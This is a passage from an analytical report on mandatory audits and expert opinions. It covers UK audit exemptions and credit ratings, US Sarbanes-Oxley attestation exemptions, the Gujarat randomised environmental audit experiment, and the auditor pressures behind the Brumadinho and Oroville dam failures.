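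This fits the worry that a requirement brings in customers who want only the certificate. A 25% lower fee may well buy fewer hours and less testing. But it could also reflect a simpler business, tidier records or tougher negotiation, and the researchers did not re-check the accounts to see how many errors the cheaper auditors had missed. The low fees are good evidence of weak demand for auditing, but much weaker evidence that the audits were bad. If the cheaper audits were worse, the average British audit improved in 2004 because the least interested companies stopped buying audits, without any auditor doing better work.

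The savings were modest. At 2003 prices, the companies that opted out saved about £7.3 million a year between them, or 27% of what the whole sample had been paying.

### Signal or assurance

*The impact of voluntary audit on credit ratings* (Dedman and Kausar, 2012) studied companies freed from the requirement by the same change, and put more weight on the audit itself. Companies that kept the audit had higher credit scores even though they reported lower average profits. Those that opted out reported less conservatively, meaning roughly that they were slower to record likely losses and quicker to record gains. On this account, raters marked them down because their profits had become less believable.

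Dedman and Kausar also doubt that anyone can isolate signalling as Lennox and Pittman tried to. Once audits become optional, some companies drop them, so outsiders can expect less assurance from companies in general. A company that keeps its audit may then look better by comparison, though its accounts are no more reliable than before. If raters grade companies partly against one another, some of the upgrades could come from this contrast rather than from inferences about the managers.

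The economy may also explain part of the improvement at the companies that kept the audit. Dedman and Kausar found that credit scores also rose between 2003 and 2004 at larger private companies, which still had to have audits. Lennox and Pittman allowed for economic conditions, but this is difficult to do precisely with only one year on each side of the change. However, a general rise in scores cannot explain why the companies that opted out were downgraded in the same year.

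Their own comparison suffers from the selection problem. Managers who already like flattering accounts may be the ones who drop the audit, in which case dropping it did not make them less careful. The researchers applied a standard correction, which first models which companies choose an audit and then adjusts the comparison, and their results held. But they acknowledge that others have found this correction highly sensitive to the details of the model. They also had to leave out companies that filed only abbreviated accounts, which may have the most to hide.

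The disagreement matters for policy. If the upgrades came from signalling, requiring audits suppresses useful information. If the differences in ratings came mostly from the auditor's checks, the exemption left lenders worse informed about a third of these companies. Both effects were probably present. Earlier research suggested that managers of small British companies saw no connection between an audit and their credit score, so few can have kept the audit to impress the raters, but a lender can still learn from a choice made for other reasons.

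*Real effects of the audit choice* (Kausar, Shroff and White, 2016) provides the best evidence that lenders and investors used this information. In the paper's natural experiment, companies took on significantly more debt, invested more, performed better and responded more strongly to new investment opportunities when financiers could see that the companies had chosen an audit. These effects were greater at companies that were short of finance and smaller at those with other ways of reassuring financiers, as one would expect if information was the cause.

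These gains went to companies that chose an audit. Financiers may have become less willing to fund companies that declined one, and a full account of the change would subtract any resulting losses.

### Auditors' opinions on internal controls

The American requirement dates from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 covers internal controls, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of a company's accounts, such as having a second person approve large payments. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess their own controls every year. Section 404(b) requires the company's auditor to test the controls and give a separate opinion, called an attestation. If the controls have a material weakness, a fault serious enough to let a material misstatement through, managers may not describe them as effective.

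An exempt company must still publish its managers' assessment of its controls and have an auditor examine its accounts, but it doesn't need an outside opinion on those controls. Many of the exemptions depend on public float, the market value of the shares that ordinary investors hold.

| Year | Companies exempt from attestation |
|---|---|
| 2004 | The requirement begins for companies with a public float of $75 million or more; the regulator repeatedly postpones it for smaller ones |
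| 2010 | Congress makes the exemption below $75 million permanent |
| 2012 | Congress exempts "emerging growth companies", which are newly public and below a revenue limit, for up to five years |
| 2020 | The regulator exempts companies with revenue below $100 million and a public float below $700 million |

Attestation is expensive for small companies. GAO found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, at 98 companies in the year they lost their exemption, between 2019 and 2023. Companies also spend on staff and software. One biotechnology company expected its audit fees to double from $500,000 to $1 million, and expected another $400,000 in internal costs.

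Investors in the smallest companies seem to have thought that the requirement cost more than it was worth. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US public companies, reviewed the evidence in 2026 when it proposed a wider exemption. It described a 2007 study by Ivy Zhang, which compared similar companies whose postponements differed in length because their financial years ended on different dates. Among companies with a median market value of $22 million, those with the longer postponement gained 1.3% more in value, or roughly $290,000 for the median company. The difference was not significant among companies with a median value of $509 million. However, the postponements came when attestation was most expensive, and the auditing regulator simplified the work in 2007.

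A threshold also gives companies a reason to stay below it, much as patent law gave them a reason not to read patents. Several studies that the SEC cites found unusually many companies just under the limits. One of them, covering 1992 to 2018, found that companies stayed below the limits mainly by borrowing instead of issuing shares. Another found that the clustering below $75 million had practically disappeared after 2010, which suggests that the effect may fade.

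### Fees saved and weaknesses hidden

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) made the fullest attempt to weigh the savings against the harm, in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*. They calculated the savings by comparing how much audit fees had risen since 2003 at exempt and non-exempt companies, according to freewritings.law (2018). They estimated total savings of $388 million between 2007 and 2014.

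The harm came from exempt companies that did not disclose weaknesses in their controls. These companies tended not to fix the weaknesses, and Ge and colleagues estimate that this reduced their operating performance by $719 million. They also estimate that the nondisclosure delayed a $935 million fall in the companies' market value.

The $719 million is a better measure of what the economy lost than the $935 million, and the two should not be added together. The $935 million decline would have happened anyway, only sooner. During the delay, buyers overpaid sellers for shares, so most of the harm was a transfer from one group of investors to another.

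Even that comparison is closer than it seems, because the $388 million covers only audit fees. The SEC gives the study's estimate as $73,165 per company per year, which implies about 5,300 company-years of exemption. On the same basis, the $719 million is about $136,000 per company per year. If attestation would have cost the average exempt company more than that in total, including staff time and consultants, the exemption saved more than it lost. In 2019 the SEC put the total cost at $210,000 a year, but it was then preparing the 2020 exemption, which applied to companies with more valuable shares. The estimate of harm is also uncertain, because the researchers couldn't observe hidden weaknesses directly and had to infer which companies had them.

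It is clearer who gained and who lost than what the net effect was. Shareholders of every exempt company shared the savings, while the losses fell on shareholders of the few companies that misreported. Investors could not easily have known beforehand which companies would misreport.

In a joint letter to the SEC opposing the wider exemption, AFREF (2026) and other campaign groups cite research indicating that only 8% to 15% of companies with ineffective controls would disclose them fully and accurately without attestation.

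Newer evidence is more favourable to the exemptions. McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues studied the 2020 exemption in *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers* (2019, last revised 2024). They compared changes at companies just below the $100 million revenue limit with changes at companies just above it, to cancel out anything that affected both groups. They found no evidence that the exempt companies reported more material weaknesses, misstated their accounts more often or made more unusual accounting estimates.

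Some of these measures could miss the problem. Once auditors stop testing a company's controls, managers may report fewer weaknesses because nobody is looking, and a misstatement enters the data only after somebody discovers it. The accounting estimates do not depend on discovery, so that result is more reassuring. The companies were also unusual, because the SEC designed the exemption for businesses, such as biotechnology firms, that spend years developing a product before they sell anything. A company with few sales has fewer opportunities to misstate them. McCallen and colleagues therefore do not contradict Ge and colleagues, who studied a different exemption in an earlier period.

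### How often attestations were right

An attestation helps investors only if it identifies weak controls before they cause harm. GAO describes a 2023 study of companies that later had to correct their accounts. Auditors had given 34% of them an adverse opinion on their controls while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. The other 66% had received a favourable opinion, which the auditors revised once the problem was public. In another study, auditors had reported material weaknesses beforehand in 36 of 127 frauds (28%).

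So auditors missed about two-thirds of the serious cases. Whether that is a poor result depends on the rate of warnings without attestation. The 8% to 15% in the campaign groups' letter isn't comparable with the 34%, because it counts disclosures among companies with weak controls, while the 34% counts warnings among companies whose accounts were wrong. If the two were comparable, attestation would at least double the rate of warnings.

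Simple comparisons of accuracy between exempt and non-exempt companies are not much help because the groups differ in other ways. According to SEC figures in the same GAO report, about 2.5% of small exempt companies a year had to make material corrections to their accounts from 2014 to 2016, compared with 2.7% of companies in the next size category, which needed attestation. The rate was 4% for emerging growth companies, which are exempt but also younger, and 1.5% for the largest companies, which had attestations but also much bigger finance departments.

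### Where reform stands in 2026

The SEC's proposal of May 2026 would go much further than the earlier exemptions. It would exempt companies with a public float below $2 billion and any company that has been public for less than five years, according to Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal*. The SEC estimates that 1,596 more companies would become exempt, about 60% of those that now need attestation. Accounting firms are trying to protect more than $400 million in fees, according to Umesh's *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (2026). If all of those fees are for attestation, they come to about $250,000 per newly exempt company, close to GAO's figure.

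About 81% of reporting companies would be exempt, but they account for only 6.5% of total public float. The law professor Georgiev (2026) objects that existing securities law focuses on each company separately, not on the market as a whole. Georgiev adds that the five-year rule would exempt some very large companies recently spun off from a parent, including GE Vernova, which has a public float of $144 billion.

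The SEC concedes that the older research may be a poor guide to the proposal's effects. Auditors have gained years of experience with controls and must now consider them even without giving a separate opinion, so attestation may cost less and add less than it once did. The proposal was still pending in late November, when A&O Shearman expected final rules on several SEC projects in early 2027 (*The SEC's Public Company Agenda*, 2026).

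In January 2026, the British government dropped a draft law that would have replaced the audit regulator with a more powerful one and applied the strictest audit rules to more large private companies (Moyser, 2026, *UK Audit Reform Bill Scrapped*). The draft law followed the collapse of the construction company Carillion in 2018. Ministers cited the cost to business and a shortage of parliamentary time, and they believed that audits had improved since the earlier failures. Investors and pension funds complained that the decision left gaps in the system. The existing regulator will still receive a firmer legal basis.

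### Who keeps an opinion when the law no longer requires it

Two-thirds of the British companies kept their audit in the first year it was optional. By contrast, the SEC estimates that fewer than 6% of exempt American companies voluntarily obtained an attestation in 2024. Price and usefulness explain the difference better than habit does, because the American companies that became exempt in 2020 rarely kept their attestations either. A British company could keep its only outside check for a few thousand pounds, while an American one already had audited accounts and would have had to pay far more for an additional opinion. How many companies keep a check after the requirement ends therefore depends heavily on what else their lenders and investors can rely on.

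For signalling to work, outsiders also have to notice the choice. GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) recommended that the SEC consider requiring companies to disclose whether they had obtained an attestation, and in 2020 the SEC added a box for this to the annual report form. Take-up, which had been up to about 7% between 2005 and 2011, did not increase. Two representatives of credit-rating agencies told GAO that a voluntary attestation would raise their confidence in a company, but a third said it might make no difference to the rating.

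When so few companies volunteer, outsiders also learn very little from a missing opinion. Suppose that 90% of companies are sound and that every volunteer is among them. If 67% volunteer, only 70% of the remaining companies are sound, so a lender has good reason to be wary of them. If 6% volunteer, 89% of the rest are sound, almost the same as the overall 90%. Outsiders could therefore learn a good deal about the companies that opted out under the British exemption, while the American exemptions mostly reduced coverage and gave investors little information.

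The effect on the quality of the opinions themselves remains uncertain. Lennox and Pittman measured ratings and fees, and the American researchers mostly examined the companies' accounts, but none had a second auditor repeat the work before and after an exemption. Companies also chose and paid their own auditors throughout, so these changes in the law cannot show whether that arrangement makes opinions less accurate.

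## Environmental audits in Gujarat: an experiment on who picks and pays the auditor

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their own auditors. They made this change for about half of the polluting plants in their study in the Indian state of Gujarat and kept the existing system for the rest. Independent engineers then repeated some of the auditors' measurements in both groups.

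### The audit requirement

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for letting industrial waste and sewage flow into the Kharicut irrigation canal. In response, the state's High Court ordered outside audits of polluting plants, in addition to inspections by the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). (3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, helped pay for the experiment.) The audit scheme began in 1996 and was the first of its kind in India.

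Whether a plant needed an audit depended on what it made, how much wastewater it produced and where the wastewater went. For example, makers of certain dyes were exempt if they discharged less than 25,000 litres a day. The most polluting plants had to use an engineering college or similar institution as their auditor, while plants in the tier below had to hire a private audit firm. The experiment covered only plants in this lower tier, most of which were textile factories.

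The auditor spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler smoke, and looked at how the plant controlled its pollution. By the following February the auditor sent the plant and the board a report with recommendations. A plant that filed no report risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, and a report that showed a violation could lead to a fine or closure. Each audit team needed qualified engineers and scientists, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor for false reports.

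Plants still shopped for an auditor. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300), and plants that disclosed a price had paid about 24,000 on average. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) put the cost of a proper audit at a textile plant at about 40,000 rupees in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a longer report on the same study. A price this far below cost strongly suggests that some auditors never took all the samples, whereas the low fees of reluctant British companies were only weak evidence of poor audits. Many of the auditors with the best reputations said they had cut back or closed their audit business because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

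The board considered the reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them. Manufacturers then asked the High Court to abolish the requirement, arguing that the board did nothing with the reports. In 2010 the court refused and ordered the board to act on them, so that the data would not "collect dust in the archives of the office", according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016).

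### How the experiment worked

The researchers worked with the board and included all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They assigned 233 plants at random to a reformed scheme and left the other 240 under the existing one. The reform covered the audits of 2009 and 2010 and had four parts:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
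- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money raised for the study, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days later and without warning, though auditors knew that re-checks were possible.
- In 2010 the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

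In late 2010 the researchers also sent the engineers to re-check some of the plants under the existing scheme. They chose these plants mainly to cover auditors who worked under both schemes. The auditors did not know that these plants could be re-checked, and the board never saw the results. Between April and July 2011, about six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups.

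### One pollutant: particles in boiler smoke

The legal limit for suspended particulate matter, the small particles and droplets in smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of the plants that chose their own auditor were within the limit, but the re-checks found that only 41% were.

The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit. Auditors reported a reading between 75% and 100% of the limit (112.5 to 150 milligrams) for 73% of the plants under the existing scheme, but only 19% of the re-checks fell in that range.

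The re-checks did not show the same bunching below the limit, as they would have if plants had cut their emissions only as far as the law demanded. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors who were only protecting dirty clients would have had no reason to make clean plants look worse. But if auditors skipped the measurements and wrote down a figure slightly below the limit, which attracts little attention, they would have made dirty plants look cleaner and very clean plants look dirtier.

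The re-checks found 59% of plants above the limit, while auditors reported 7% above it. Even if every plant in that 7% was a real violator, auditors passed roughly 52 of every 59 violators, or 88%.

Under the reform, 39% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks. The bunching had shrunk a good deal, but some auditors were evidently still making up numbers.

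### Accuracy across all pollutants

The pattern was similar for the eight pollutants the researchers analysed, five in water and three in air. The table gives approximate shares calculated from Duflo and colleagues' estimates.

| Readings within the legal limit | Plant picks and pays the auditor | Reformed scheme |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
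| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The same reasoning as for particles implies that auditors wrongly passed at least 65% of over-limit readings under the existing scheme and at least 14% under the reform.

Some of the 29-point difference may not be the auditors' fault. Plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the engineers were, so a plant could have switched on its filters for the audit and off again afterwards. But this would not explain why the difference narrowed under the reform, because plants facing a stricter auditor had more reason to do it.

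The reform changed how the same auditors reported, rather than attracting better ones. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both schemes at once. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at a plant under the reform than at one under the existing scheme. These firms knew how to do an accurate audit but mostly didn't do one for clients who chose them.

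The reform did not increase the share of plants that filed an audit report. About 70% of the plants under it filed each year, compared with 74% of the other plants in the first year and 64% in the second, and these differences could be due to chance. Some of the plants that didn't file had closed or claimed to be exempt, but others took the risk, even though they could lose their electricity.

### Whether the plants polluted less

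Average emissions at plants under the reform fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network the four economists belong to, reports a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance.

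Yet the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. The drop in pollution came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, which cleaned up considerably but mostly stayed above the limit.

The board's use of its powers explains this well. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the utilities in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases. An accurate report was therefore a serious risk for the worst polluters but not for plants slightly over the limit. If the board had also ignored large violations, more truthful audits might have changed nothing.

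The fall in emissions is less certain than the improvement in the reports. The estimate depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the existing scheme. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations and was only just statistically significant. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because the plants had a history of violations and other samples from them were also far above average.

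The researchers ran a separate experiment on inspections alongside this one. Extra visits by recently retired board staff raised the number of inspections from about two to four a year at a random half of plants. The board cited these plants for more violations, but in the preliminary results pollution did not fall significantly. The best estimate was a reduction of about 0.1 standard deviations, and neither experiment was precise enough to show whether better audits reduce pollution more than extra inspections do.

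Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the audit reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, mainly from lower pollution. The cost estimate includes the equipment plants installed but not the expense of running it, so the true gain was probably smaller.

### What the experiment can and cannot separate

Every plant in both groups had to be audited, so the experiment compared two ways of designing an audit requirement. The results cannot show whether Gujarat was better off with its original scheme than with none. They do show that a requirement can produce reports for many years while giving the regulator very little information.

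The experiment also tested the four parts of the reform together, because there were too few plants to test each part separately. The researchers argue that the parts depend on one another, which is sensible but was not tested. They reason that auditors who were only paid more could keep the extra money or share it with the plant. Re-checks alone would be a weak deterrent while plants still preferred lenient auditors, and assigning auditors at random would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of sampling.

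There is some evidence about the effects of individual parts of the reform. Auditors reported gradually less pollution at plants under the reform through 2009, probably because the plants were becoming cleaner. Reported pollution then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, with no similar jump at the other plants. The bonus probably caused the jump, but it started for all auditors under the reform at the same time, so another change that affected only these plants at the turn of the year could also have caused it.

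Auditors under the existing scheme became more accurate after engineers unexpectedly re-checked one of their plants, so re-checks also seem to have had an effect of their own.

The higher fee alone was probably not enough to stop auditors from inventing readings. Auditors received about 21,000 rupees more per audit under the reform, but travelling to the plant and taking proper samples cost about 26,000. An auditor who had been inventing readings would, on average, have earned more by continuing to do so.

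There is no similar clue to how much of the effect came from assigning auditors at random and how much came from paying them centrally. A government that wanted to adopt only one of these measures, for example by letting companies choose an assessor but paying the assessor from a common fund, could not tell from the Gujarat results whether that would work.

### Who pays in factory inspections elsewhere

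Global brands hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. Sometimes the brand pays for the audit and sometimes the factory does, while the rest of the arrangement stays much the same. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid. They also reported fewer when the individual auditor had visited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

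This evidence supports the Gujarat results with data from a different industry and many countries. But nobody randomly assigned who paid for each audit or re-checked the factories. Factories that pay for their own audits might have fewer violations, in which case their auditors would be reporting accurately. The findings about training and experience are harder to explain that way, and they suggest that even an auditor with no reason to please anyone can miss a violation such as a blocked fire exit.

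The finding about repeat visits supports rotating individual auditors. But Gujarat's original scheme already limited how long a firm could audit the same plant, and the reports were still unreliable. Replacing one firm with another does not help much when every firm in the market needs a reputation for leniency.

### What Gujarat adopted

The researchers recommended random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks, but not the bonus for accuracy. The board's leaders approved all three in 2012. Because the High Court had created the scheme, it also had to approve the changes, and the reform took effect only on 23 January 2015, according to 3ie. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can influence who audits a particular plant. According to J-PAL, the plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price.

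The board had not adopted the re-checks by 2019. Officials were still examining the auditors' reports instead of sending engineers to repeat the measurements. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable" and left the rest for later. 3ie suggests that the reason may have been a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors.

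The lack of re-checks is a serious omission. Random assignment removes the auditor's incentive to please a plant in the hope of being hired again, but an auditor can still save money by skipping the samples, and a plant can still offer a bribe. Without re-checks, the board also cannot know whether its auditors are as accurate as those in the experiment.

Later evidence is limited but discouraging. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), reviewed the audit reports of 26 large industrial units for 2017–18 and 2018–19. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, found that the auditors' air readings did not match those from the board's inspections or from continuous monitors. Only six of the 26 reports calculated the total pollution a unit emitted, and five of those calculations were wrong. The board had not challenged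 the auditors about the missing figures, and the public could not see the reports. CAG concluded that the scheme's purpose was "defeated".

CAG did not say how large the mismatches were, or whether auditors' readings were usually too low. Its sample included power stations and refineries, while the experiment had covered small and medium-sized plants. So although the review shows that errors were getting past the officials who read the reports, it cannot show that false reporting had returned to its old level.

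The board was also short of staff. The cumulative number of permits it had granted under the main pollution laws more than tripled between 2007–08 and 2019–20, from 9,251 to 30,964, while the number of samples it analysed rose by only a quarter. In 2018 the state abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts. The reductions in pollution during the experiment had depended on plants' fear of the board, which is harder to sustain with fewer staff.

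### From one state to the whole country

Other Indian states were slow to copy the scheme. Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted on versions of it but changed nothing, and in 2019 plants there still only had to certify their own compliance once a year. Unlike Gujarat, these states had no court order and no existing body of auditors to build on.

The national government has taken up part of the idea. The Environment Audit Rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025, require registered auditors to be matched with projects by "a random assignment method". An auditor may not accept gifts from the company or audit a project whose environmental impact assessment it prepared. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They also include audits commissioned by a project's owner among an auditor's tasks. If such an audit could count as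 proof of compliance, companies could again shop for a favourable opinion.

Much will depend on the National Productivity Council, which the government chose in March 2026 to certify auditors and monitor their work. The council could re-check the auditors' readings, as the engineers did in the experiment. But it is a slightly odd choice to oversee audits of industry because it belongs to the government department that promotes industry, as Hindustan Times' *National Productivity Council to strengthen environmental compliance mechanisms* reports.

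The audits matter more now because the government has relaxed other controls. Operating permits used to expire after five to 15 years, but under guidelines amended in January 2026 they last until a regulator cancels them. The same guidelines let registered private auditors visit plants and verify compliance. Environmentalists fear that this could let industry do as it likes, according to Hindustan Times' *Env ministry amends guidelines for industries to cut repeated renewals, compliance burden*. In June 2026 the environment minister presented the mandatory audits as a way to enforce environmental standards and curb illegal mining, as the news agency ANI reported in *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026).

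## Dam safety: required expert opinions before the Brumadinho and Oroville failures

Brazil and the United States both require owners of large or hazardous dams to have engineers examine them regularly and report on their safety. In January 2019 a mine dam at Brumadinho, Brazil, collapsed and killed 270 people, four months after an outside assessor had declared it stable. Independent consultants had reviewed Oroville Dam in California every five years, but its main spillway broke up in February 2017, and the authorities ordered about 188,000 people to leave their homes. The investigations of these two failures come much closer to showing how an individual assessor reached a wrong answer than the re-checks in Gujarat, which could measure only how often auditors were wrong.

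### The stability declaration

The Brumadinho dam held tailings, the slurry of crushed rock and water left after a mine extracts the ore. Starting in 1976, builders raised the wall in stages, each time partly on top of the tailings already behind it, until it was 86 metres high. Its owner, the iron-ore company Vale, stopped adding tailings in 2016.

A 2012 federal rule in Brazil required owners of mining dams to complete a safety inspection every year and issue a declaration of stability, according to *Nota Técnica nº 05/2019* (2019), a technical note from the National Mining Agency (ANM). An engineer had to take formal professional responsibility for the inspection report supporting the declaration. In November 2015 the Fundão tailings dam near Mariana collapsed and killed 19 people, although an engineering firm had declared it stable that July. As part of the response, the regulator required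 declarations twice a year from 2017 and made the owner sign them along with the engineer, according to slides from ANM (2021). Owners continued to choose and pay the engineers who assessed their dams.

Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026) explains that operations at the dam have to stop without a declaration. An engineer who refused to sign could therefore cost the client a great deal of money within days.

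### The factor of safety

A slope's factor of safety is the strength resisting a slide divided by the load driving it. At exactly 1, the slope is about to fail. Engineers require a margin above 1 because they estimate the strength from samples at a limited number of points, and rain or drilling can later change that strength.

The result of a stability calculation for tailings depends heavily on which strength engineers use. When wet tailings deform slowly, water drains out and friction still holds the grains together. When they deform quickly, trapped water carries part of the load, and the whole mass can suddenly flow like a liquid. Engineers call this liquefaction and check for it with a separate calculation that uses the tailings' strength when water cannot drain.

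Experts advising Vale had recommended a minimum factor of safety of 1.3 for this undrained case, but the assessor, TÜV SÜD, calculated 1.09. At 1.3, the slope would reach the point of failure if the tailings were 23% weaker than estimated (1 − 1/1.3), but at 1.09 they would need to be only 8% weaker. That is a small error for material that nobody can inspect directly.

Brazilian rules at the time left the minimum for this calculation to the engineer's judgement. TÜV SÜD could therefore accept a lower minimum than the experts had recommended and call the dam stable at 1.09 without breaching a legal limit.

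### How TÜV SÜD came to sign

TÜV SÜD is a German testing and certification company that worked for Vale through a Brazilian subsidiary. Potamos, a Brazilian consultancy, had done the calculation earlier, while working on the dam's periodic safety review in 2017, and had also arrived at an undrained factor of safety well below 1.3. Vale then gave the review to TÜV SÜD.

On 13 May 2018 Makoto Namba, an engineer at the subsidiary, wrote to colleagues that the dam would probably fall short of 1.3. Namba wrote that, strictly speaking, they could not sign the declaration, and that not signing would immediately halt all activity at the mine. Namba expected Vale to pressure them, as always, and ask whether they would sign if the dam did not pass. Estado de Minas' *Caso Brumadinho* (2026) reports that, according to the victims' lawyers, messages from the same month also show employees worrying that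 the firm would lose contracts with Vale if it refused.

TÜV SÜD signed declarations certifying the Brumadinho dam in June 2018 and again in September. Prosecutors say Vale had first assigned the September declaration to another firm, Tractebel, which would not certify the dam.

If the prosecutors are right, this was a clear case of opinion shopping. Namba's email is hard to reconcile with the more innocent explanation, that Vale changed consultants because experts disagreed about the method, as they often do about tailings. Namba did not dispute the 1.3 minimum, knew what a refusal would mean for Vale, and predicted how Vale would react. Evidence about assessors' motives is usually statistical, like the finding that factory audits reported fewer violations when the factory paid for them, but in this case an assessor described the pressure in writing before he signed.

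The SEC, which had jurisdiction because Vale's shares trade in New York, also alleged that since 2016 the company had manipulated several dam safety audits and obtained fraudulent stability certificates (SEC, 2022). Vale denied this, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims* (2022). The parties settled for $55.9 million in March 2023 (NYU SEED, a database of SEC cases), so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

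A re-check like those in Gujarat might not have helped much, since a second engineer would probably have calculated a safety factor close to 1.09, as Potamos had. An independent reviewer would have had to read the calculation behind the declaration and know that the recommended minimum was 1.3.

### The defence and the trials

TÜV SÜD denies responsibility. According to TNOnline's *Tribunal de Munique realiza audiências em processo contra TÜV SÜD*, the company says that its subsidiary's declarations complied with Brazilian law and technical standards, that the dam was stable when the engineers signed, and that an official inspection in November 2018 found no safety problems. The German parent company also argues that it took no part in issuing the declarations and that nobody has conclusively shown that the declarations caused the collapse.

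The argument about legal standards has some force, because the rules set no figure for the undrained case. The claim that the dam was stable at the time is weaker. The dam stood for another four months, but a safety margin is meant to cover what might happen next. Officials at the November inspection could hardly have detected a thin margin without repeating the stability calculation.

Causation is harder to settle. An expert panel commissioned by Vale concluded that a steep slope and a high water level, among other factors, had created the conditions for the Brumadinho collapse, and that the monitoring systems had detected no significant movement beforehand (The Chemical Engineer, *Several factors led to fatal Brazil dam collapse, reports expert panel*, 2020). The panel had a technical remit, so its *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure* (Robertson, de Melo and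 colleagues, 2019) did not examine why anyone had signed the safety opinion. The mining agency said that Vale had withheld information that could have prevented the disaster.

Brazil's Federal Police later identified drilling into the dam, with injected water, as the decisive cause. Defence lawyers argued that this made the original charges obsolete, which described liquefaction without a specific trigger. In June 2026, the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional matters, unanimously disagreed and refused to end the case against three TÜV SÜD engineers and one from Vale, according to Gazeta's *STJ mantém ações contra funcionários por rompimento da barragem em Brumadinho*. The judge who wrote the decision treated long neglect and a final trigger as complementary explanations. This makes engineering sense, because a dam with a 9% margin can absorb much less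 disturbance than one with a 30% margin.

Two weeks earlier, the same court had reinstated the charges against Vale's former chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman, according to Estado de Minas' *Ex-presidente da Vale volta a ser réu em ações pelo desastre* (2026). The criminal case now has 18 defendants: 16 people and the two companies. A federal court began hearing evidence in February 2026 and has planned 76 sessions up to May 2027, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Justiça inicia audiências sobre rompimento de barragem em Brumadinho* (2026).

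In Munich, 1,456 survivors and relatives of victims and two Brazilian municipalities are suing TÜV SÜD for more than €600 million. They argue that a refusal to certify would have led to evacuations, restrictions on the mine and public warnings. On 2 December 2026 the court heard its first witness from the company, Marlísio Oliveira Cecílio Júnior, the specialist whose liquefaction study Namba discussed in his email. Último Segundo expects a ruling in 2027, which would be nearly nine years after the certification was signed. Liability is therefore slow to offset pressure from a client who can withdraw work the next month.

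### Oroville and the five-yearly review

Oroville is the tallest dam in the United States and belongs to the California Department of Water Resources. Because it produces hydropower, it needs a licence from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Part 12D of the commission's rules requires owners of larger dams, and of dams whose failure would endanger lives, to have an independent consultant inspect them every five years. The consultant must be an experienced engineer who has not recently been the owner's employee, and FERC must approve the choice. But the owner selects and pays the consultant, much as Vale did. FERC staff and state inspectors also visited the dam.

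The spillway is a long concrete chute that carries surplus water down a hillside. On 7 February 2017, water entered cracks and joints in the chute's floor and lifted a section of it from below. The fast-flowing water then tore away the concrete and the poor-quality rock underneath.

A rough calculation shows why small gaps mattered. If water moving at 20 metres a second hits a raised edge and stops, its pressure equals that of a column of water about 20 metres high (v²/2g). A concrete slab 40 centimetres thick weighs as much as a layer of water one metre deep. If 5% of the stopped water's pressure spread under the slab, it would cancel the slab's weight, leaving only the steel anchors to hold it down. At Oroville, the anchors were set in rock that was weak in places.

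The operators reduced the flow down the damaged chute, and the lake rose until it spilled over the emergency spillway for the first time. The bare hillside below eroded so fast that the authorities feared the emergency spillway's concrete crest would collapse. They ordered the evacuation on 12 February, and nobody died.

### Why the reviews missed the weaknesses

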